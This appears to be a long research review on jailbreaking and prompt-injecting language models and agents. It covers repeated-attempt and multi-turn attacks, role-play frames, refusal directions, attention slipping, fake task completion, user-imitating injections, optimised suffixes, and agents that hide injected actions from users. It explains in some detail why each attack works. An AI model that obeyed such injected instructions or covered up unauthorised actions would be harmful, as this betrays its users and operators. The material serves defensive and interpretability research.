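Repeating a harmful request can work without any frame or earlier agreement. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without changing the wording. None succeeded with one attempt each, but with 100 attempts each, half of the requests produced at least one reply that a language model judged harmful. A cruder check, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, although some of the replies were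 incoherent or off topic.

Two studies from May 2026 give more detail on what extra turns contribute. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns and compared them with single messages that had the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more turns. In the subject areas where single messages did worst, the success rate of six-turn conversations was up to 44.8 percentage points higher.

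Because each script had only one attempt, this result supports the view that the conversation itself matters. But the comparison favoured the conversations, because Song and colleagues had kept scripts that worked on their test models, while a different system wrote the single messages. The two-turn and six-turn scripts also had different aims, so the widening gap may partly reflect the choice of requests.

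Repeating the same scripts also helped a great deal. On Llama 3.1, the success rate rose from 68% with one attempt to 94% within ten. Llama Guard judged which attempts succeeded, and it agreed with human raters on 93% of the Llama 3.1 replies they checked.

The other study, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. It first gave each attack its usual resources, with up to 50 messages to the model, then limited each to ten messages, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. Three of the attacks depended heavily on the larger allowance. ActorBreaker, which can switch to a different approach after a failure, lost 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model.

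Crescendo hardly changed, losing about 3 points on one model and gaining up to 5 on the others, so its success didn't depend on a long search. It writes each message in response to the model's last reply, and Zhang and colleagues found that the method of writing messages explained more of the difference between attacks than the rules for retrying did. This fits the idea that an attacker can build on a model's earlier answers. However, their main comparisons include no single-message attack, and even the limited version of Crescendo had several chances.

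The study also tested an attack called Foot-In-The-Door, which gets a model to comply in small steps. With its usual resources and its own judge, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-4o and 71% on GPT-5. Limiting the number of messages reduced these rates only to 79% and 65%, but they fell to 18% and 12% when three judges all had to agree that the full attack had succeeded. A model can take many small steps without providing what the attacker wanted, and the attack's high reported rates came more from a lenient definition of success than from extra tries.

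A further turn also differs from a fresh attempt because the model's earlier refusals stay in the conversation, which can raise or lower compliance depending on the model and the request. Jordan tested making an excessive request, getting a refusal, and then asking for less. On Claude Opus 5, compliance with the smaller request rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, and three other Anthropic models also complied more. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The gains disappeared when Jordan used requests from public safety tests, many of which asked for usable material such as instructions or code.

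The repeated-tries objection doesn't explain the Wharton result. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of individual conversations in which the model complied, so running more conversations couldn't raise the rate by itself. The objection also doesn't explain Miao and colleagues' comparison of a bare agreement with a full answer, because they used one invented conversation per request. It applies mainly to claims that longer attacks are stronger because they are longer. To test those claims, researchers need to give single messages and conversations the same number of calls to the model, as *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) approximately does. Total success across repeated tries still matters to someone defending a system, since an attacker who can keep trying benefits from any success, whether it came from persuasion or luck.

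## What changes inside the model when a frame removes a refusal?

When a role-play frame removes a refusal, the model's internal state still separates harmful requests from harmless ones while the model reads them. The separation is much weaker where the answer begins, and researchers have restored refusals by strengthening it there. Gradual attacks over several turns seem to work differently, because the model's internal representation of the harmful reply comes to resemble that of a harmless one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

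### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that jailbreaks work because safety training fails in two ways. This early explanation is still in use.

Researchers call one cause of this failure competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. In one attack, the user tells the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model obeys because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would be very unusual after such an opening, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the attack on GPT-4 stopped working.

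The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Models learn their general abilities from much more text, and more varied text, than safety training covers. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as a cipher, without having learned to refuse it in that form. Another example from Wei and colleagues is a long run of unrelated requests, which resembles the list frames described earlier.

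Attacks built on these ideas got answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to all 32 harmful requests in a set adapted from the developers' safety tests. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger model with the same training aims would have the same conflict between them and may have more abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both categories, and places phrases such as "for research" under competing objectives. The "heron" game could belong to either category. Its rules make following instructions conflict with the company's order, but safety training may also have included few such games. Both explanations predict that the model complies, so we can't distinguish them from its answers alone.

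The two explanations suggest different things about the model's internal state. If objectives compete, there could be a clear internal signal that the request is harmful, which something else outweighs. If safety training never covered this kind of request, the signal may be missing. Wei and colleagues saw only the models' answers, so testing this required other researchers who could read and edit a model's internals.

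### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers, and each of its layers updates that list. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model, it contains 4,096 numbers. A hidden state can carry information only about its own token and the tokens before it.

A hidden state with two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper, and one with 4,096 is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They averaged the hidden states for harmful instructions, did the same for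 harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is the refusal direction. To erase it from a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$, they scaled $\mathbf{r}$ to length one, written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and removed the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x})$$

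If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ were $(1, 0)$, a state of $(3, 2)$ would become $(0, 2)$. After this edit, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because Arditi and colleagues changed the hidden states and left the prompts alone, the experiment shows that this direction influences refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

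Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at the instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the tokens just after it. A jailbreak could therefore suppress the refusal while the internal sign of harm remained. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety and those for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused.

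### Eight versions of a role-play frame

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li, applies these methods to context-framing attacks. The researchers wrote four frames and put the matched harmful and harmless requests described earlier into each one: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. The main tests used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

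The frames cut average refusal rates to between 0% and 10%. Without them, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

The researchers divided each frame into three parts to find out which ones mattered. The persona gives the model an identity and an assignment, the scenario describes the situation around the request, and the part they called the suffix contains the task, rules and answer format that follow the request. Here, "suffix" means this part of the frame, not a second-instruction suffix or an optimised one.

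They then tested all eight combinations. The table gives averages for three of the models over 457 harmful requests. The remaining replies neither refused nor gave harmful help.

| Parts present | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
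| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part had a large effect alone. The scenario raised harmful help by only 5.4 percentage points when the researchers added it to a bare request, but by 39.4 points when the suffix was already there. The difference between these gains measures how much the two parts depend on each other:

$$(65.8 - 26.4) - (19.3 - 13.9) = 34.0$$

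Testing each part separately would therefore have badly underestimated the effect of the whole frame. This fits the guessing game, which is harmless without its rule about revealing the word. That rule makes little sense on its own.

With the fourth model included, the figure was 35 points without the persona but −9 points with it. One likely reason for the reversal is that the persona had already raised harmful help so much that the scenario and suffix had less to add. The exact figures depend on an automatic judge, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain. In the worst case, different labels could reverse the sign of either figure, but they could not remove the gain from adding either the scenario or the suffix to the other.

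A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give harmful help. The refusal rate was about 24% both with a persona and scenario and with a scenario and suffix, but the scenario and suffix produced harmful help 15 percentage points more often.

### Where the signal weakens

The researchers next measured how strongly the hidden states distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average state for the matching harmful ones and called the difference a contrast. Because the paired requests share a topic and form, much of the contrast should reflect the harmful aim.

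They calculated one contrast without the frame, $\mathbf{r}$, and another with it, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The projection score gives the amount of the original contrast that survives:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the inner product of the framed and unframed contrasts, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The denominator is the squared length of the unframed contrast, plus a tiny constant that the paper adds to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means the framed contrast is as strong as the original in the original direction, and 0 means nothing remains in that direction.

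Suppose the unframed contrast is $(2, 0)$, so its squared length is 4. A framed contrast of $(1.8, 0.3)$ scores $3.6/4 = 0.9$, so almost all of the signal survives. A framed contrast of $(0.5, 1)$ scores $1/4 = 0.25$. This contrast is still more than half as long as the original, but its larger component is perpendicular to the original. A low score can mean the contrast has shrunk, turned or both.

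The researchers computed this score separately over the tokens of the request and over the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which are the last ones the model reads before it writes. The results below are for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and are averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. The first two columns of scores cover requests that the model refused without the frame but not with it.

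| Model | At the request | At the answer's start, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No refusals kept |

Most of the contrast between harmful and harmless remained at the request, but only about a tenth remained at the start of the answer. The researchers call this safety-relay attenuation, where "relay" means the proposed link between the internal sign of harm and the decision to refuse. In Llama, the contrast kept 99% of its length at the request and 29% at the start of the answer, where it also turned further from its original direction.

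Part of this pattern follows from how the models work. The suffix comes after the request, and later text can't alter the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the suffix couldn't have weakened the contrast at the request. The last two columns are better evidence because they compare the same place in the text, where the signal was two to three times as strong when the model kept refusing.

That comparison also has a weakness, because the models refused few requests once the frames were added. Under the academic frame, Llama still refused only 4 of the 457 AdvBench requests in the comparison. The researchers repeated the analysis with a shared reference contrast and without the smallest groups, and the gap remained on both sets of requests for all three models that still refused some requests.

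The pattern also appeared beyond the main tests. On Llama 3.1 70B, the security-exercise frame raised the rate of harmful help from 2.5% to 34.2%. When the frame turned a refusal into harmful help, the score was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer. The pattern also held for frames that other language models wrote. Qwen3 still gave harmful help in about 90% of framed cases when it was allowed to reason before answering.

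### Bringing the refusal back

A weak signal might accompany a lost refusal without causing it. To test this, the researchers kept the framed prompt unchanged and added the difference between the unframed and framed contrasts to the hidden states at the start of the answer. If the weak signal was the cause, strengthening it this way should make the model refuse again.

The edit often made the models refuse framed requests. With the best settings, Llama refused every request in this test under all four frames. The effect was less reliable elsewhere. On Qwen3, the edit raised refusal by 99 percentage points under the security-exercise frame but by only 0.2 points under the military one. The opposite edit, applied to bare requests, stopped the models from refusing in up to 97% of cases, though it had a much smaller effect on Qwen3.

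"Restoring" the signal slightly overstates what the edits did, because the strongest results came from adding 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference, which pushed the model beyond its unframed state. The researchers also calculated and tested the edits on the same requests, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

A second experiment separated these steps. The researchers calculated the average change that each part of a frame made to the hidden states, then reversed that change on 258 other requests. Reversing the scenario's effect in prompts with the suffix but no persona reduced harmful help by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. Earlier analyses in the project had already used 230 of these 258 requests.

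The same edit also made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising those refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. These results show that the edited states influence refusal, but not that the edit restores the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because an edit that made a model refuse everything would also bring back its refusals of harmful requests. The edit would make a poor defence because it also blocks harmless requests.

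The researchers also looked for the components responsible in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention heads are parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer with outputs recorded without the scenario reduced harmful help by 56.2 points. The reverse replacement, in a prompt without the scenario, raised it by only 20.5 points, so these heads clearly influence harmful help but don't control it on their own.

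It remains unclear what these heads do. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguished carrying out an activity from analysing it, but the effect also changed when they reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. They failed to find a chain of components leading from the suffix to the refusal.

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2027) provides separate support for the general idea. Across twelve scenarios, pushing hidden states in the direction associated with the scenario lowered an internal refusal score.

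### Crescendo and replies that look harmless

The role-play frames contain an explicit harmful request. In Crescendo, the gradual attack mentioned in the previous section, the attacker avoids stating the request and instead keeps referring back to the model's answers, asking for a little more each time. In one test conversation, the first question was about a country's defences in a past war, and the fourth was about how its soldiers had made an improvised weapon.

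In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested the multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B and on a version with circuit breakers, which is extra training that disrupts the hidden states behind harmful replies. An automated attacker made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the protected one. The study that introduced circuit breakers found that they reduced the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%.

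The automatic scorer's verdicts didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand and analysed those. They first trained a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. It was more than 99% accurate on examples that weren't in its training data.

They then gave each model the final harmful reply from a Crescendo attack, preceded by different amounts of the conversation. The reply itself never changed, so any change in its hidden states had to come from the context. As they included more earlier turns, the probe generally classed fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. With the whole conversation included, the reply looked more harmless than harmful to the probe. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the probe classed many more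 tokens as harmful.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no question looks obviously harmful, the model's hidden states stay in a "benign" region and it keeps complying. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything needed for a harmful answer, but the hidden states still resemble those from a harmless exchange.

In some conversations, the model's own earlier answers were part of the cause. When the researchers prevented the final reply from drawing on those answers, the probe sometimes classified more of the reply as harmful. In other conversations this made little difference, and the user's questions seemed to matter more. Putting the whole history into one user message also changed almost nothing, which agrees with the earlier result that an invented answer helped the attacker even without speaker labels.

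This evidence is weaker than the role-play study's in one respect, because the researchers read the hidden states but didn't edit them to see whether the model would then refuse. They also acknowledge that they can't be sure the probe measures harmfulness. It was trained on single exchanges, so it may react to some other feature of long conversations, such as their style. Still, the hidden states in these conversations differ from those of single harmful requests, which could explain why a defence trained on single requests works so poorly.

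### Attention to the harmful request

The context might also weaken a refusal by drawing attention away from the request. Each attention head divides its attention among the tokens before it, and the shares add up to 1. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the share that goes to the harmful request as the model starts its answer. They divided it by the share that the same request receives without the attack:

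$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{share during the attack}}{\text{share without the attack}}$$

They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first with GCG, which searches for optimised suffixes. On Gemma 2, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over the search. Any added text takes some attention from the request, because the attention shares have a fixed total. But the suffix stayed the same length throughout the search, so its length can't explain the fall.

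The other two attacks were AutoDAN, which refines a readable template around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many invented exchanges before the request. For both, the researchers started with successful attacks and replaced random parts of the added text with a placeholder. The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

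To counter this, Hu and colleagues proposed attention sharpening, which makes large shares of attention larger and small ones smaller. When they tested it on attack prompts that had all succeeded before, 51% still worked on average. The defence made answers to ordinary questions slightly worse. A judge preferred the models' answers to a reference model's 81% of the time, down from 83%.

The improvement doesn't prove that renewed attention to the request stopped the attacks. In a simplified case with two tokens, suppose the request has 40% of the attention and the frame has 60%. One setting of the method squares both shares and rescales them to add up to 1:

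$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.31$$

Hu and colleagues recognise that the request may receive less attention once a frame is added. They argue that this could also defeat an attack, because a model that attends too little to the request can't give a useful harmful answer. Refusals and useless answers both lower the success rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish them.

### Do these accounts conflict?

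The role-play and Crescendo results can both be true, even though one finds a lasting internal sign of harm and the other finds that harm comes to look harmless. A role-play prompt contains the harmful request, while the last message in a Crescendo attack may contain nothing that looks harmful by itself. The researchers also took their measurements in different places. One study measured the request and the start of the answer, and the other measured the finished reply.

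These results also match the two explanations from 2023 fairly well. In the role-play attacks, a sign of harm is present but has too little influence on the answer, as might happen if the model's objectives compete. In Crescendo, the sign seems to fade, which looks more like safety training that doesn't extend to long conversations. This is only an interpretation, because neither study tested the 2023 explanations directly.

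Attention slipping could be one cause of the weakened relay. The tokens at the start of an answer get information about the request through attention, and attention heads influenced refusal in the role-play study. But that study didn't measure how much attention the request received, and it found that parts of the model that don't handle attention also mattered. Hu and colleagues didn't test simple role-play frames.

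A game that develops over several turns could involve all of these effects. Researchers could give the same conversations matched harmful and harmless endings, then measure the contrast between the two versions at the final demand and at the start of the answer, along with the model's attention to the demand. The game would resemble role-play if the contrast were strong at the demand but weak at the start of the answer, and Crescendo if it were already weak at the demand.

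Such work needs access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial systems. Larger models may also behave differently. The 70-billion-parameter Llama still refused 65% of framed requests, far more than the small models did, although the researchers tested it with only one of the four frames. They wrote all four frames themselves and tested only English requests.

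The three attack studies also used harmful requests, not requests to reveal a secret in a system prompt. Different kinds of refusal have separate directions but respond similarly to steering, so a frame could plausibly weaken a refusal to reveal a secret in a similar way. Nobody has yet tested this with a secret like "heron". In such a test, the harmless half of each pair could be a request for a word that the company allows the assistant to reveal.

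## How can a suffix make a model answer one question and obey another instruction?

A model receives the user's question and any added instruction in the same stream of text. If it treats the added instruction as part of the task, it answers the question and carries out the instruction in the same reply. A bare added command often fails on recent models, so attackers present it as a step in the user's task, as a new request after a finished one, or as the user's own words.

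### Two tasks in one reply

Suppose someone asks the company's assistant why geese fly in a V, and ends the message with a sentence asking it to give the code word after its answer. The model processes that sentence through the same attention mechanism as the rest of its input, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

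People often put two requests in one message, such as a question and an instruction to answer it in French, and a helpful model does both. If the model treats the extra sentence as a second request, it explains that each goose gains lift from air pushed up by the bird ahead, and then writes "heron".

The company's order forbids only the second task, so a model can resist the attack by explaining the V and leaving out the word, without refusing the whole message. The attack works only if the model treats the extra sentence as an instruction and fails to apply the company's higher-ranking order against it.

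An agent can carry out the second task where the user doesn't see it. Many agents work in a loop known as ReAct, in which they reason about the request, call a tool, read the result, and repeat until they write a final reply. An agent with access to email could send the code word to a stranger during this loop and then give a normal answer about geese.

Success rates for bare instructions vary widely. *TopicAttack* (2025) placed unrelated instructions, such as a request to write an advertisement, in documents that models read to answer a question. On three small models from 2024 with no added defence, a bare instruction worked 54% to 71% of the time with one set of questions and 21% to 27% with another. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested attacks that had to make an agent take an unauthorised action, using 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. A bare instruction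 worked less than 4% of the time on each of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is harder to make a model take a wrong action than to make it add text to an answer, so better training may explain only part of the difference.

### Who can add the instruction

If the user adds the suffix, the target is usually the company. The user can read the secret directly in the reply, and can reword the request and try again.

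A link can put the same sentence into someone else's message. Some assistants accept links that open a chat with text already filled in, so the person who clicks may send words that a stranger wrote. The text arrives under the user label with the user's authority, even though the user is the victim. This doesn't fit neatly into the usual division, in which the attacker in a direct injection is the person typing. A defence that treats only documents and tool output as untrusted would miss it.

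Tools offer another route for attack, because an agent reads each tool's name and description to decide when and how to use it. *ContextLeak* (2026) studies malicious tools that look like a normal part of the agent's work. Their descriptions make information from the conversation seem necessary for a correct result, so the agent includes it in the tool's input. The descriptions don't have to tell the agent to leak anything, and the tool call itself sends the information out.

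Most tool descriptions rank high in the order of authority given earlier, but Damianakis and Psounis give no authority to those that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

A document can reach anyone whose assistant reads it, but its author usually must write the instruction without knowing what the user will ask. The author also doesn't see the reply, so they need an outbound channel to collect any private information. Text in a document should have no authority, so the model has a reason to ignore the instruction even if the company has no rule against the requested action.

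### Why a correct answer hides the attack

In the example from Chang and colleagues, the attack is task-preserving because the report goes to both the supervisor and the attacker. If the report went only to the attacker, the attack would be task-disrupting, and the user would have a reason to investigate.

Automatic checks can miss the second task, just as a satisfied user can. Some checks give the agent a task with a known answer and look for that answer in the reply. A reply that correctly explains how geese fly and then adds "heron" would pass, and so would a correct reply from an agent that had secretly sent an email. To find the second task, a check has to examine everything the agent did and compare it with what the user authorised.

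Three of the six real attacks that Chang and colleagues examined were task-preserving:

- **GitHub:** a user asked an agent to deal with a reported problem in a public software project. Instructions in the report also made the agent publish information from private projects.
- **Claude's computer-use agent:** a user asked the agent to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and one of the steps was a disguised destructive command. The agent had rejected the same command when it was written openly.
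- **Microsoft 365 Copilot:** the assistant summarised a document about Albert Einstein as requested, then asked whether the summary was helpful. The user's answer triggered an instruction to store a malicious rule in the assistant's memory.

Chang and colleagues chose these six cases for their variety, so the cases don't show that half of all attacks preserve the task. The label describes what the attacker intended, so it still applies if the agent does the user's task badly.

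A normal-looking reply doesn't prove that the agent completed the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to check for urgent emails. An injected instruction makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks plausible, so the user misses the deadline.

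Lee and colleagues therefore measured concealment separately. They divided the attack success rate (ASR) into a covert rate (CSR), for successes that the final reply doesn't reveal, and an overt rate (OSR), for those it does:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{CSR} + \text{OSR}$$

Attacks with similar success rates can differ greatly in how often they stay hidden. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that imitated chat markers succeeded in 32.1% of all attempts, but only 2.6% of all attempts succeeded without the reply revealing the attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a note written as if by the user succeeded in 41.8% of all attempts, and 34.7% of all attempts succeeded and stayed hidden. GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack.

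The order of the agent's work seems to affect whether an attack is covert. Among 2,087 successful attacks, the agent returned to the user's task after the injected action in 67.7% of the covert ones, but went straight to the final reply in 70.9% of the overt ones. Lee and colleagues explain that the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

They then changed the attacks to make agents return to the user's task more often, and covert successes increased in every comparison. But the changed attacks also succeeded more often overall. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, the note posing as the user succeeded more often, but about half of its successes were covert both before and after the change. The order of work therefore explains only some of the concealment. The results may not apply to agents that show users their intermediate steps.

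Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the final reply, and many attacks that did the first failed at the second. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. On Claude Opus 4.5, harmful actions were much rarer, and only about 24% of them passed the check. Users can often open a record of the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for most people to inspect effectively.

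### Nine differences that matter to a defence

Chang and colleagues classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system it enters. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions with two categories each, and one is whether the attack preserves the user's task.

| Dimension | Categories | How a defence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted | Limits on untrusted text don't cover a trusted file that an attacker has altered |
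| Fragmentation | One piece or several | Each piece looks harmless when a filter checks it alone |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | A human reviewer never sees the instruction |
| Interpretability | Readable or in need of decoding | The model can read an encoding that the filter can't |
| Conditionality | Always active or active under a condition | A test that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing |
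| Agent state | No lasting change or a lasting change | A stored rule survives after someone removes the original text |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | A related instruction looks like ordinary task material |
| Effect | Changes actions or only content | The agent uses the expected tool but sends money to the wrong account |
| User's task | Disrupted or preserved | A correct result hides an unauthorised effect |

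An attack can combine these dimensions to defeat several checks at once. The reply about geese preserves the user's task and changes only the content of an answer the agent was going to write anyway, so it passes both a check for unexpected actions and a check for the right answer.

In another of the six cases, an attacker altered a legitimate Skill, a package of instructions that an agent follows to do a task. The attacker added an instruction in characters that Claude could read but people couldn't see. The user had chosen to install the Skill, so a rule that restricted only untrusted sources would have let the added instruction through.

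To test whether these distinctions matter in practice, Chang and colleagues took 40 existing attacks that had all failed against GPT-5.6-Luna and generated a variant of each that depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. Seven of the 40 variants succeeded. This shows that a model can resist every tested injection of one kind and still be vulnerable to another. It doesn't show that attacks like these variants are generally stronger, because none of the originals had worked and the success rate could only rise.

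### Making the addition look like part of the task

In the GitHub and PDF cases, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in outside material. The agent couldn't do its job if it ignored all of those instructions, so it had to work out which steps the user's request covered.

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) built tests that mix legitimate and injected tasks in one input. They argue that filters based on familiar attack phrases fail because attackers can reword an instruction without changing its purpose. Their defence compares each task's purpose with what the application is supposed to do.

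A request for a code word clearly has a different purpose from a question about geese. The difference is harder to see when a harmful command appears among setup instructions, because every step appears to serve the same purpose. The defence would then need to determine what the command does.

### False signs that the task is finished

An attacker can also add a fake reply that makes the user's request look finished. The model may then treat the next instruction as a new request. *TopicAttack* credits this technique, called fake completion, to Willison (2023).

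In its tests on the three small models, fake completion raised the success rate from 54–71% to 85–97% with one set of questions, and from 21–27% to 80–96% with the other. But it succeeded at most 10% of the time against models trained with SecAlign, which teaches them to prefer legitimate instructions to injected ones.

*TopicAttack* then added an invented conversation that moved gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's. Against SecAlign, this succeeded more than 90% of the time on two models but less than 1% of the time on the third. The more attention a model gave the injected instruction relative to the original one, the more often the attack worked. This agrees with the earlier evidence on attention but doesn't prove that attention caused the attack to succeed.

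*TopicAttack* counted a success whenever the reply contained the result of the injected instruction, even if the model ignored the original question, so these figures don't measure how often the user still got a correct answer. A false sign that the first task is finished could easily lead a model to skip it, which would make the attack easier to notice.

### Text that sounds like a trusted role

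A model should recognize from its labels that a web page is outside material, even if a sentence on the page sounds like a user wrote it. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh the label, an effect they call role confusion. Text that imitates a trusted role gains some of that role's authority.

They measured this with probes, as in the Crescendo study. They trained the probes on the same passages of web text under five different role labels, so the probes could learn only what the labels changed. They then tried the probes on a conversation about gardening. The model's private reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. It scored 83% without any labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text.

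Similarly, when the researchers labelled real users' messages as tool output, the messages still scored 76% to 88% for the user role in four models. A command on a web page can therefore look much like a command from the user to these models.

Ye and colleagues next tested whether this affected behaviour. They wrote fake reasoning that justified answering a harmful request and added it to the user's message. This attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when they kept the argument and removed the model's typical reasoning style. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, so the style mattered far more than the quality of the argument.

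Another experiment is closer to a second-instruction suffix. An agent had to summarise a web page that also contained a command to upload a private file. The researchers used 212 introductions to the command, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest for the user role and 70% when it scored highest.

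The command never changed, so its wording can't explain the difference. But the introductions may have affected the agent in other ways, for example by making the command seem more important. A higher user score also predicted success among introductions that were all worded as coming from the user, which makes role confusion a more convincing explanation. The researchers used the probes on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

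Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that an injection works better when it imitates the user. An injection worded as a system notice succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, while an urgent note claiming to come from the user succeeded 20% to 42% of the time. The two differed in urgency and wording too, so imitation of the user may not account for the whole gap.

A web page that asks for "heron" might therefore succeed by sounding like the user. A real user already has that role, so the company's order is the only obstacle. Ye and colleagues found that the later text came, the less it looked like part of the system prompt, whatever its label. An order to protect the code word may therefore be less effective near the end of a long system prompt.

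### Optimised suffixes

Optimised suffixes come from a separate line of research, which began with jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, which adds a string to a harmful request and improves it step by step. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changes in the input would affect the output, to find promising replacement tokens. It tests some of these, keeps the best, and repeats. Hofer and colleagues write the aim of such a search as

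$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\left(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's string, $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is the rest of the input, and $C$ combines them. The attacker searches for the string that makes the model, with parameters $\theta$, most likely to produce the output $y^*$, which is often just the start of a reply agreeing to the request.

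Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, but strings found this way sometimes work on other models. The 2023 study built strings using two versions of the open model Vicuna and reported success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM 2, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. In 2024, Fu and colleagues used a similar search in *Imprompter* to make agents collect personal details from a conversation and send them to an attacker.

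*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that suffixes transfer unevenly. Some worked on many requests and others on few. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which has weaker safety training, than suffixes built on Qwen did to Llama.

Dziemian and colleagues found a similar pattern in human-written attacks. The 44 attacks in their benchmark that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attack that gets past a resistant model has passed a harder test, which could explain the pattern for both kinds of attack.

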